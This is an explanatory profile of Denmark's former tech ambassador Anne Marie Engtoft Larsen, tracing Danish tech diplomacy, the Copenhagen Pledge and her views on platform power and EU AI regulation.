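# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, Denmark's Tech Ambassador from 2020 to 2026, on Big Tech and the Governance of AI

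## Who is Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, and what does a tech ambassador do?

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen was Denmark's tech ambassador from 2020 to August 2026. A tech ambassador is a diplomat accredited to the technology industry rather than to a country. Denmark created the first such post in 2017. As ambassador, she represented the Danish government to Big Tech (the few largest technology companies, mostly American, such as Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft) and to the rest of the industry. She also represented Denmark in international talks on AI and other new technologies. She then left to join Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum company.

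Since 2023 she has used the name Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, though the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) still listed her as Engtoft Larsen in an organisation chart issued in January 2024.

### Why Denmark sent an ambassador to an industry

The idea of a tech ambassador came from Anders Samuelsen, the Danish foreign minister. When he announced it in January 2017, he said companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries". The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017) repeated the remark on 26 May, when Samuelsen appointed Casper Klynge, then Denmark's ambassador to Indonesia.

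The ambassador's duties were less clear. Samuelsen told the Washington Post that the role was "definitely not going to be symbolic", and Vanian (2017), in *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'*, identified the two concrete tasks Samuelsen had mentioned. The first was investment, as Facebook and Apple were planning large data centres in Denmark, and Facebook expected its Odense site to bring about 150 jobs. The second was privacy, meaning how these companies collect, store and share information about people. So from the start, Denmark wanted the same person to court the companies and to question them.

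Klynge made much the same case as his minister. He told Reuters in June 2017, in an interview carried in SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley*, that many technology companies had far more influence than most nations. In support, the article placed Denmark's 2016 gross domestic product between the market values of Facebook and Oracle. The comparison is loose, since GDP measures a year's output and market value is the price of all a company's shares. Samuelsen's argument doesn't depend on it, because he was concerned with whose decisions affect Danish life. The government took that concern seriously enough to make technological diplomacy one of five foreign policy priorities, alongside national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and a group made up of migration, instability and terrorism.

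The ministry called its programme TechPlomacy, and gathering information was a large part of the plan. HuffPost's *TechPlomacy*, an early Danish argument for the approach, described embassies as "satellite outposts" that would supply information about technology for policymaking at home.

### From the World Economic Forum to the foreign ministry

Klynge took up the post on 1 September 2017 and left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft. According to The Copenhagen Post, he indicated to the newspaper Politiken that he had found it hard to get the companies into meaningful discussions. The next foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, wanted a new strategy and a relaunch with firmer goals, which he called a "tech version 2.0".

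Kofod chose someone from outside the diplomatic service. *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (Wenande, 2020) reported on 24 August 2020 that Engtoft Larsen had been appointed at 33, younger than any previous Danish ambassador. She seems to have started in October, the month Martin Rune Hoxer, head of the Danish innovation centre in Shanghai, gave for her appointment in a 2021 interview with the Australian publication FST Government.

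*Meet the Ambassador*, her official biography from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two degrees in international business and politics from Copenhagen Business School and a master's in international development from the London School of Economics. She had worked as a political adviser in the Danish parliament and sat on the board of the Danish Consumer Council. From 2017 to 2020 she worked in Geneva for the World Economic Forum, the organisation best known for its annual meeting in Davos. She led work there on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" (the Forum's name for the present wave of new technologies) and on global public goods. Her job was to get companies, governments and civil society to work together on the obstacles that keep useful technology from spreading responsibly. Her work as ambassador was similar, except that she represented a state.

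### How the post works

Tech diplomacy is a state's diplomacy with technology companies and about technology. In an April 2023 interview with the researcher Courtney Radsch for the website Tech Policy Press, Engtoft Larsen called it "an effort to update diplomacy to the 21st century" (transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador*). She argued that Denmark had for centuries sent diplomats to countries where it had something at stake, such as a war, an export market or a cultural tie. In her view, companies now shape Danish markets and democracy too, so diplomats have to deal with them.

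She qualified this, as Samuelsen had not in his 2017 remarks, by saying that companies don't have the legitimacy of a country because nobody can vote them in or out. She also saw a role for diplomacy alongside legislation. Good regulation would take time, she said, and until it was in place a diplomat could press the companies on what mattered to Denmark. Even afterwards, Denmark would expect them to do more than obey the law.

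The ambassador heads a ministry office, still called Techplomacy, which is part of the foreign policy branch along with the offices for security policy and economic security. Its mandate is global. In the 2023 interview, Engtoft Larsen said her team was divided between California and Copenhagen and worked with a network of about 20 Danish embassies, including those in Singapore, India, Kenya, Ghana, Mexico City and Brussels. These are ordinary embassies in places that had a big technology industry or where technology was having a large effect.

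The office's daily work looks much like any embassy's. In the autumn of 2025 it advertised for an adviser on quantum technology and cybersecurity in Palo Alto. The notice, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tech Advisor*, lists the duties as writing diplomatic cables, reporting home in Danish on regulation and industry news, keeping up contacts with companies, and preparing visits by ministers. The other half of the office's work is with governments. The ministry's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the office's 2026 description of itself, lists the EU, NATO, the UN and bilateral partnerships as the places where the office tries to influence the rules.

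Biographies of Engtoft Larsen differ on whether the office also had a base in China. It had one under Klynge, when the notice *Introducing TechPlomacy* placed the office in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. In 2021 Hoxer still referred to representatives of the tech ambassador in the Danish embassy in Beijing. By April 2023 Engtoft Larsen placed her team only in California and Copenhagen, and described Beijing as one embassy in the wider network. The ministry's current description also lists two offices. SICW's *Speaker*, a biography for a conference in Singapore, uses her new surname but still lists all three cities. The separate presence in Beijing had probably ended by the spring of 2023, though no explanation from the ministry or from her has come to light.

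### The strategy of 2021 and the move to Copenhagen

Kofod's relaunch produced Denmark's first written strategy for tech diplomacy, which was published in February 2021 and ran to 2023. Its three themes were democracy, security, and the responsibility of technology companies towards society. Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) summarised the aim as technology that supports democratic values and human rights and helps with global problems, above all the climate crisis. Denmark would pursue this with like-minded countries, companies and organisations, and through the EU and NATO. Ruengchinda's *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'* gave the central principle as equal treatment, meaning that the rights and laws that apply offline should also apply online.

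Two years later Engtoft Larsen explained the themes. Responsibility meant that companies should build transparency and accountability into a product from the beginning. Democracy included protecting human rights and the rule of law at a time when both were weakening. Security covered cyberattacks and "dual-use" technology, which can be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) found the new strategy "more critical in tone" than the approach of the Klynge years. It also noted that the buzzword TechPlomacy had become less prominent, though the office was using the name in 2026. The institute advised the ministry to seek tangible change while staying realistic about how much influence Denmark has.

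Engtoft Larsen worked from Silicon Valley for a little under three years, not for her whole term as is often reported. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the ambassador would move to Copenhagen on 1 August. The announcement gives no year, but only 2023 fits, because she was still living in California in April 2023 and the ministry promised a new strategy "later this year", which eventually came out in April 2024.

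The ministry's main reason was that the problems were no longer confined to the American West Coast. Supply chains, regulation and the war in Ukraine had made technology a matter for foreign and security policy everywhere, and the ambassador could work more easily with Brussels, the Nordic countries, Asia and Africa from Copenhagen. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, by then foreign minister, stressed technology's growing role in the EU. Engtoft Larsen added that the dialogue with the American companies had reached "a level of maturity" at which her team in Silicon Valley could run it from day to day. Her claim came only three years after Klynge's complaint, and the announcement contains no example to support it. The team did stay, and in late 2025 it was working in Palo Alto under a deputy tech ambassador.

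### The turn towards Europe in 2024

The ministry called the move "a prelude" to the second strategy. According to a Euronews report from April 2024, carried by Nordot, that strategy was launched the previous week and runs until 2026. The English version, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), followed in May. It is a statement of government policy. Engtoft Larsen led the office that had to carry it out, but she is not answerable for its wording in the way she is for what she says in an interview.

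Four areas replace the three themes:

- dialogue with the technology industry about geopolitics
- responsible governance of new technologies, AI and quantum technology first among them
- security cooperation, mainly through NATO and the EU
- global norms and partnerships

They keep much of the 2021 programme. The ministry still wanted companies to protect privacy and children, act against disinformation, and open their algorithms to more scrutiny. But in 2024 it described the United States and China as racing to master the decisive technologies while Europe only wrote rules. It concluded that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules" and that Europe also needed companies of its own.

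A list in the strategy helps explain the worry. Of the world's 30 largest technology companies by market value in February 2024, 22 were American and two were from the EU: ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and SAP, a German software company.

The ministry took on tasks that had little to do with criticizing Big Tech. It would bring leading European technology companies together to discuss Europe's position, help Danish firms export, and attract foreign investment, and it would prioritize this work up to and during Denmark's EU presidency in 2025. It would also hire one specialist in AI and one in quantum technology. The quantum specialist was for an international quantum hub inside the ministry, already planned in the government's national quantum strategy.

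The 2021 strategy was mostly about how powerful companies should behave, while the new one was also about which companies Europe should have. This revived the double task of 2017 in another form. Samuelsen had hoped to win data centres from the same firms he meant to question about privacy. His successors asked one office both to argue for restraint and to promote an industry. The ministry speaks of a "balance between managing risks and embracing opportunities". That phrase describes the problem well enough, but it gives diplomats no guidance on which should take priority when the two conflict.

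### Departure in August 2026

Engtoft Larsen left the foreign ministry in mid-August 2026. An organisation chart from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) still listed her as head of the Techplomacy office on 5 August. On 7 September, Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) reported that she had started three weeks earlier as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum. The company grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and works on quantum photonics, which uses light to carry information and may provide a foundation for future quantum computers.

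Some conference sites have outdated profiles of her. V2 Security's *Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard* still lists her as ambassador, and the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* has her new title above a biography from her old job.

In her new job, she has continued to promote one theme of the 2024 strategy. On 3 September, in Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026), she called for more Danish and European investment in quantum technology and warned that foreign buyers could take over companies like hers. She was speaking for a company that stands to gain from such investment, so her statement reflects its interests rather than Danish policy. Klynge also went from the ambassador post to a technology company.

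Louise Lund Henneberg is standing in for Engtoft Larsen. A Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) chart dated 21 August lists her as acting head of the office. Henneberg is a career diplomat who previously led the quantum hub and served as the office's acting deputy director, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. Ditte Bjerregaard, a former deputy, was acting tech ambassador before Henneberg, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile* and the OECD's *Ditte Bjerregaard*. She apparently held the role for a time during Engtoft Larsen's term, but the dates and the reason are unclear. It is not known whether Denmark has since chosen a permanent successor.

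## What does she say technology companies owe to democracies?

Engtoft Larsen says technology companies owe it to democracies to obey the law and, because lawmakers usually act late, to do more than it requires. She made this argument most fully in the April 2023 interview with Courtney Radsch that Hendrix published. Much of it had already appeared in an article she wrote in Danish two years earlier.

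### Power that nobody voted for

She begins with how much of life the companies now shape. In the interview she said they are with her "from the moment I wake up to the moment I go to bed", in her work, her friendships and her news. She made a similar point about the economy to Tech Monitor in 2021, saying that "a pretty small group of companies" had become critical to financial markets, labour markets and a country's ability to prosper. Yet she told Radsch that the people who build these products don't go to work each morning wondering what matters most to a Dane. She was accusing them of indifference rather than malice, and her argument depends only on the indifference.

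Engtoft Larsen also makes an argument about legitimacy. In *Fælles om den digitale fremtid* ("Together on the digital future"), she objected to a few private companies' guidelines setting the terms for politics and public conversation (Engtoft Larsen, 2021). She wrote that elected governments and the people they represent should set the frame for technology. She cited a 2020 report for the foreign ministry in which only 3 percent of Danes wanted companies to write the guidelines for new technology, while most would give the job to international organisations. That preference supports her call for a strong EU voice better than it supports having a national ambassador.

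The article also describes her concern that opaque algorithms were amplifying misinformation and conspiracy theories even in stable democracies, and that digital technology had given authoritarian forces in Belarus and Myanmar new means of surveillance and censorship.

She gave Radsch two explanations for why the law comes late, and they don't quite agree. She said that twenty-seven EU governments cannot write a law in weeks, and shouldn't, because the slow procedure gives citizens and civil society a say. But she also conceded that Europe had been "a little too slow" to regulate. Until a law is in place, Denmark tells the companies what it expects of them.

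She said Europe regulates every other industry, so regulating the technology industry is not unusual. This argument doesn't depend on comparing technology companies to states, which matters only for the claim that Denmark should send a diplomat.

Her expectations that go beyond the law are the weakest part, since no parliament has voted on them and no court can enforce them. Corneliu Bjola, who studies diplomacy at Oxford, told Tech Monitor that citizens shouldn't want government and Big Tech working too closely together, "especially if the legal framework is not very well defined". Her diplomacy is meant to cover a period when it isn't well defined. Part of her reply is that Denmark is open about what it wants. She wrote in 2021 that it had published its three aims, which diplomats rarely do, so that companies and citizens could see them. But the published aims don't reveal what Danish diplomats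 and the companies say to each other.

### Services that know less about their users

Radsch asked Engtoft Larsen how much progress she was making on privacy, given that the quarrel with Silicon Valley was really about business models. Engtoft Larsen answered that the companies should ask how little they need to know about their users. A video site, for example, doesn't need a viewer's political or sexual preferences to be worth watching. She wanted companies to invest in AI services that use less personal data, and she defended end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

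The same platforms serve people in Denmark and in Myanmar, so she wanted systems that are safe to use wherever the user lives, not just companies that deserve trust. One example was a digital identity that tells a website only whether someone is over 18. She linked this to "middleware", the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's term for independent software that sits between a platform and its users and filters what they see. That is a different proposal, and the case for the age check doesn't depend on it.

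EU law has since addressed part of this. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows that the user is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data such as political opinions or sexual orientation. Platforms can still use most other data about adults to target advertising.

She saw companies beginning to change "to some degree" and named Apple as one that was maturing. But Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so collecting less data costs it little. Change is harder for companies that depend on targeted advertising, and she named none that had changed course.

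### Moderators who can read Danish

Engtoft Larsen also wanted companies to employ people who understand the languages they moderate. She told Radsch that platforms had many moderators for English, with an American election coming the next year, and very few for languages that hardly anyone on the US West Coast speaks. In her view, Danish democracy depends on some moderators knowing Danish. She acknowledged there may be no strong business case for serving six million Danes, so she treated it as part of the companies' responsibility to society.

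She made the same argument for Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, where not every app store was available in the Inuit language. She put the number of Greenlanders at about 35,000, but the island has roughly 56,000 inhabitants, which is still a tiny market.

She didn't say how many moderators spoke Danish. The Digital Services Act has since required the largest platforms to report their moderation staff for each official EU language, including Danish. Greenlandic and Faroese aren't official EU languages, and neither Greenland nor the Faroe Islands belongs to the EU. Their speakers still depend on Danish diplomats to ask for what EU law requires for Danish.

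### Platforms and the press

When Radsch asked whether platforms should decide which news outlets may appear on them, Engtoft Larsen said "of course" they shouldn't, and pointed to Australia. Her account is broadly correct. In February 2021 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, blocked news in Australia for about a week during a dispute over a bill to make platforms pay publishers. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the bill.

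She concluded from the episode that platforms have immense power over the press but also depend on the news it produces. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second looks weaker now. In August 2023, a few months after the interview, Meta began blocking news in Canada over a similar law. That block lasted far longer than a week, which suggests that Meta doesn't depend on news very much.

She also didn't think that European payments to publishers were solving the problem. The money, she said, "covers maybe one journalist per news outlet per year". She cited no source, and the "maybe" suggests a rough guess. An average would also hide large differences between outlets, because one salary could save a local weekly but would make little difference to a national daily. Her conclusion that payments on this scale don't change the business model of the press depends only on the order of magnitude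 being right.

She wanted social media companies and the traditional press to cooperate. She argued that together they form the "new town square", and that both would be culpable if they let public debate decay while fighting over revenue. She also blamed the public a little for preferring TikTok videos to well-researched articles. An ambassador could bring the two sides together to look for a shared interest in trustworthy information. But the Australian dispute was about money, and the platforms could block the publishers' content. Talking about shared interests seems unlikely to change that.

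### Tech for Democracy and the Copenhagen Pledge

Denmark's largest attempt to get companies to accept obligations of this kind was Tech for Democracy. Engtoft Larsen had announced in her 2021 article that Denmark would bring a democracy initiative to President Biden's planned summit of democracies. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tech for Democracy*, it began in November 2021 with "Days of Action" and a virtual conference on the 18th. A "year of action" followed. (Euronews, in its April 2024 interview with her, prints the name as "Tech For Diplomacy", apparently in error.)

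The framework was the Copenhagen Pledge, a text that governments, companies and civil society organisations could all sign. WACC's *The Copenhagen Pledge* (2022) reproduces it in full. Signatories made six commitments, the first three about public debate and the others about civil society:

- to apply democratic values and human rights in designing and using technology
- to share good practice and work together on solutions
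- to develop digital public goods (software, data and standards that anyone may use and adapt) for taking part in democracy online
- to support technology that helps civil society guard against human rights abuses
- to improve digital skills and safety
- to narrow digital divides

None of the six mentions how much data a company collects, how many moderators it employs or what it pays for news. A company could sign and carry on with every practice that Engtoft Larsen criticised in 2023.

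TechTarget's *Tech for democracy gains traction but may pay lip service* named Twitter, Google and Microsoft among more than 150 signatories of the Copenhagen Pledge in the autumn of 2022. Microsoft acknowledged in *Joining the Copenhagen Pledge* (2022) that technology's potential to support democracy "is not guaranteed". GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for software developers, promised in *Why we signed the Copenhagen Pledge on Tech for Democracy* (2022) to work with governments and civil society.

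The best account of what followed is *Tech for Democracy*, a 2023 DIIS report by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, written in collaboration with the foreign ministry. It counts 202 signatories, but its breakdown adds up to 209: 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 pledges on behalf of national governments and 13 academic institutions. The breakdown therefore contains an error or some double counting. Denmark and the United States had 24 signatories each, and Ghana had 14.

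To sign, an organisation filled in a survey, ticked the commitments it wanted and explained how it would meet them. Four in five chose to share best practices, but only 58 percent chose to develop digital public goods, and only three signatories explicitly promised funding.

Two analysts criticized the pledge early on. Holger Mueller of the technology analysis firm Constellation Research told TechTarget that companies didn't have to prove they were keeping their word. Vernon Keenan objected that the pledge never defines the "shared democratic values" it refers to.

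The DIIS researchers reached much the same judgement after more than thirty interviews. They wrote that there had been little monitoring, so the pledge's impact was "yet to be seen". Some companies were deeply involved, but few set aside resources, and the industry was laying off its ethics and human rights teams at the time. Fejerskov and colleagues didn't present their work as a formal evaluation, but they were working with the ministry and had little reason to be harsher than the evidence required.

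Ten "action coalitions", partnerships on subjects such as transparency and election information, did the practical work and produced a good deal of research. One surveyed more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries about their digital needs. Another, led by the aid organisation DanChurchAid, documented online abuse of women who defend human rights and used its findings to recommend better moderation. A participant told the DIIS researchers that their coalition had first asked how technology could help its work, but by the end was asking how technology could do no harm.

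One of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' goals was a partnership to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide. In *KPI 12*, the ministry lists the coalitions as an achievement but admits that none of them dealt with genocide, and that in this area "we have not yet had the impact that was envisioned".

The coalition described in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action coalition on responsible technology*, which included the telecoms companies Telia and Ericsson, ran until December 2023. DIIS had warned that wavering political support in Denmark could make the whole initiative fade. The ministry still describes Tech for Democracy in the present tense, but no later check on whether signatories kept their promises has been found.

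### Does an ambassador give companies the standing of states?

Danes raised this objection before the first ambassador had started work. Martin Marcussen, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, told the American broadcaster NPR that sending an ambassador to companies implies "that these companies have the same status as sovereign states". Palmer quoted the remark in *Denmark's digital ambassador*, an article in a student magazine at the Hertie School in Berlin. Palmer argued that by creating the post, Denmark tells companies that enough wealth can buy a political status like a nation's, and opens policymaking to undue influence.

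Samuelsen had invited the criticism by telling the newspaper Politiken that the companies had become "a type of new nations". Klynge, the first ambassador, was vaguer. When VentureBeat asked what else follows from treating a business like a nation-state, he replied that it "recalibrates how we look at the company" (*Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy*, 2019).

Engtoft Larsen replies that power is different from legitimacy, and that companies nobody elects lack a country's right to decide. This answers the legal form of the objection. Denmark has not given Google immunity from its courts or a say in its laws, and a government can negotiate with a powerful body without recognising it as an equal. Priya Guha, a former British consul-general in San Francisco, told Tech Monitor that diplomats had also dealt with dominant industrial companies in the 1920s and 1930s.

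Her office has been less careful. In 2026 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still said that company power "rivals nation states", without her qualification about elections.

She has less of an answer to the practical form of the objection, which is that companies benefit simply from appearing beside a government and could do so while promising very little. Fejerskov and colleagues noted that Tech for Democracy "lends great legitimacy" to those who use it for visibility, and they recorded criticism that the initiative was sometimes too closely aligned with the technology sector.

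But the companies had not asked to be treated like states. Klynge had struggled to get them to talk, and DIIS's *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities* concluded that these "quasi-states" didn't want diplomatic relations.

### After January 2025

The change of administration in Washington cast doubt on her assumption that democratic governments and American companies are ultimately on the same side. She had relied on it in 2023, when she insisted that European regulation was "not an anti-American tech agenda", and in 2024, when she told Euronews that tech diplomacy was one way to keep "the Western tech industry" on "the right side of history".

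The second Trump administration treated European rules as an attack. Bômont (2025), in *Reining in the US 'Tech-Industrial Complex'*, describes repeated tariff threats meant to undermine them. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II and Digital Governance*, describes a systematic campaign for deregulation on both sides of the Atlantic and advises the EU to explain that the Digital Services Act requires transparency, not censorship. Bômont is more hopeful, arguing that the EU can stand by its rules and still cooperate with the administration, which has shown little willingness to defend the companies in disputes with national authorities.

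It is hard to establish how Engtoft Larsen responded, because no speech, article or interview of hers from 2025 or 2026 on platforms, disinformation or company power has been found in Danish or English. Some may well exist: the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of her press appearances stops in September 2023, and a 2025 media conference in Copenhagen listed her as a speaker. Susanne Kovács's documentary about her, *Techplomacy*, came out in 2026. The Danish Film Institute's synopsis, which is the filmmakers' description rather than a statement of hers, presents her progress as under threat from Trump.

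The documented change came earlier. By April 2024, nine months before Trump returned to office, she was telling Euronews that overseas companies still "determine" Europe's technological landscape, and that Europe had to stop acting as 27 separate markets if it wanted its start-ups to stay. This matched the turn towards Europe in her ministry's new strategy.

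## How does she think AI should be governed?

Engtoft Larsen wants elected governments to decide where people may rely on AI, and to take the time to do it properly. She explained this most fully in the interview with Radsch that Hendrix published in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and until the law was ready, she recommended "erring on the side of caution" with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. She said it was a good time to "slow down a little bit" and ask how society wanted to use these systems, and that saying so didn't make her a Luddite.

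She did not say who should slow down. In an open letter a month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Radsch brought the letter up, but Engtoft Larsen neither backed nor rejected it. She spoke about how quickly society adopts the technology, which applies more to organizations that use AI, such as a Danish municipality, than to developers such as OpenAI.

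She argued for patience partly because Europe has to consult so many people. She put the number at "more than 350 million", but the EU had almost 450 million inhabitants. The mistake doesn't weaken her argument, since a larger population is more reason to consult. The history of the AI Act also supports her. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, in large part because of ChatGPT. A quicker procedure would probably have produced a law without them.

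### Warehouses and welfare offices

She would regulate AI mainly according to its use. She thought it would be "great" if GPT-4 could reduce a warehouse's energy use, but she was more cautious about welfare benefits and the courts, where mistakes fall on individual people. After Radsch described an African American man whom police arrested because software had matched his face to a video from a state he had never visited, Engtoft Larsen replied that some uses would have to wait for rules and others might need several rounds of approval. In her view, a court could not rely on an AI decision unless someone could explain it and a human had reviewed it.

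The AI Act follows the same idea, and she was partly describing the draft when she spoke of "high risk areas of use". The Act bans a few practices and lists high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits and helping judges research and apply the law. Software that saves energy in a warehouse is normally on neither list and carries almost no duties.

The Act requires less human review than she asked for. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations using them must assign competent staff to do so, but nobody has to review every decision. The rule closest to her several rounds of approval covers systems that identify people at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police. People can also demand an explanation of certain high-risk decisions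 that significantly affect them.

Sorting AI by use is difficult for general-purpose models, which have no single use. GPT-4, for example, could be used in both the warehouse and the welfare office. The Act therefore also puts duties on the companies that develop such models, whatever customers later do with them. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The closest Engtoft Larsen came to proposing such rules in 2023 was to say that policymakers needed "full visibility" of how powerful the technology was.

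The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed the timetable on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

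| Rules | Examples | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Scoring people by their social behaviour | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency | Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone | Benefits, courts, hiring, credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
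| High-risk uses, inside products | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for "a broad pause", and the law firm COBALT notes that the deadline for the transparency duties has not changed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments ban more uses of AI and expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

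The delay still affects the protections that mattered most to Engtoft Larsen. FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Danes have some protection in the meantime under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects since 2018. But the GDPR allows exceptions, and the restriction may not apply if an official merely signs off on a machine's suggestion.

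The AI Act applies in Denmark subject to the country's opt-out from EU justice policy, as Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes. As a result, the Act's limits on live facial recognition by police don't bind Denmark, although the case Radsch put to her was a wrongful arrest.

In June 2025 a Danish national taskforce set a goal of using AI in public services to free at least 50 million working hours by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. Engtoft Larsen had said two years earlier that she would rather talk to a person about her medical records or her child's welfare. The plan would conflict with her view if the hours came from the conversations and decisions she wanted people to keep, but not necessarily if they came from paperwork.

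### Who owns the data, and who gets paid

Her views on ownership begin with the Danish language. She told Radsch that few other countries would ever publish Danish data for training AI, so Denmark does it itself through a public website that collects language resources. She didn't want a future in which technology works in English and Danish belongs to the old, analogue world. She also welcomed artificial data, which a model generates to fill gaps where little real text exists. This could help a language as small as Greenlandic, but she didn't mention the risk that a model that is poor at a language will produce bad examples of it, which may then be used to train another model.

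Radsch asked who should own, or be paid for, the data behind generative AI. Engtoft Larsen answered with the example of the iPhone. Apple designed a beautiful product, she said, but built it on publicly funded technology such as GPS and the internet. She didn't want the same thing to happen with AI and people's languages. She thought communities that supply data should receive compensation, especially indigenous groups and other minorities. She was more relaxed about Danish data, because Danes are used to paying for shared infrastructure through their taxes.

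She didn't say who would pay, how much, or who could accept the money on behalf of everyone who speaks a language. The AI Act doesn't settle these questions either. The copyright policy and training summary it requires may help rights holders discover that a company has used their work, but neither obliges the company to pay a community for its language.

Payment is also hard to reconcile with her other proposal, for more open-source software and digital public goods. If anyone may use a data set, Google can use it without paying. A community can give its language data away, charge for it, or write a licence that does some of both, but enforcing such a licence would take lawyers and money.

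Part of her answer was for indigenous communities to avoid negotiating with technology companies by building their own applications from open software and their own data. She compared a small group bargaining with such a company to David facing Goliath. If communities built their own applications, people would be "tech makers" as well as takers. She admitted that this might sound "a bit of a utopian idea". Open software lowers the cost of building an application, but a community as small as Greenland's still has to find engineers and computing power, and she named no public fund that would pay for them.

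### One market instead of 27

By April 2024 she was talking less about restraint and more about European companies. She told Euronews that Denmark's new priorities included making Europe a "tech superpower" that could compete with American and Chinese giants. She has complained that Europe is divided into 27 markets. A start-up that must deal with a new jurisdiction each time it expands has good reason to move to America, where it can grow within one large market.

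Denmark had a chance to act on this in the second half of 2025, when it chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council intends to strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy* reported that its digital aims included competitiveness in AI and cloud computing. Caroline Stage Olsen, the digital minister, wanted the Omnibus, the Commission's plan to simplify digital law, to cover the AI Act and the Digital Services Act as well. She said in July that there were "no sacred cows", according to *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November.

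No statement by Engtoft Larsen on AI from those six months has been found, so her view of the proposal when it appeared isn't known. The nearest evidence is from a panel she spoke on in Davos on 21 January 2026, three weeks after the presidency ended. Thian quotes her in *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation* as saying, "We're not going to regulate ourselves to success." She thought Europe had to innovate and invest, and that rules and innovation could support each other.

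She did not favour protectionism either. "I don't want to buy a worst-off product just because it's European," she said. This was close to the official line, since the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, issued on 18 November 2025 during the Danish presidency, also rejected "isolation or protectionism".

She thought the Omnibus would not "make or break" a European technology. The main problem, in her view, came after a start-up's second or third large round of investment, when only American companies had enough money to buy it. She also called the idea that Europe lacks a culture of innovation "BS", and pointed out that Europe exports more AI talent than it imports. That fits her diagnosis, since it suggests that Europe has too few companies able to keep its skilled people.

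Her two positions conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act is one set of rules for the whole EU, so it removes a little of the fragmentation she complains about. And if start-ups mainly lack capital, lighter rules won't supply it. If her diagnosis is right, the postponement would do little for companies and would delay the protections she asked for in 2023, which is a reason to oppose it. Thian doesn't report that she drew this conclusion, and it would have put her at odds with Stage Olsen.

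Regulating high-risk AI systems conflicts with helping the small companies that make them. Much of the cost of documenting and testing such a system is fixed, so it is a bigger burden for a firm of twenty people than for Microsoft. She didn't say which rules, if any, she would relax for small companies.

Engtoft Larsen also defended the rules because of their influence abroad. She said ministers from the Global South had urged Europe to hold its position because it was setting standards where no others existed. She did not name the ministers. The claim that no other standards existed is too strong for AI, since China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023 and South Korea's general AI law took effect the day after she spoke.

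### A north star without binding force

Her main hope for worldwide rules was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on shared principles for digital technology and AI that UN members were negotiating in 2024. In April of that year, she told Euronews it would become the "north star" for tech diplomats. During the talks, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *National statement Denmark* also called the Compact "humanity's North Star". Denmark used the image again at a later meeting.

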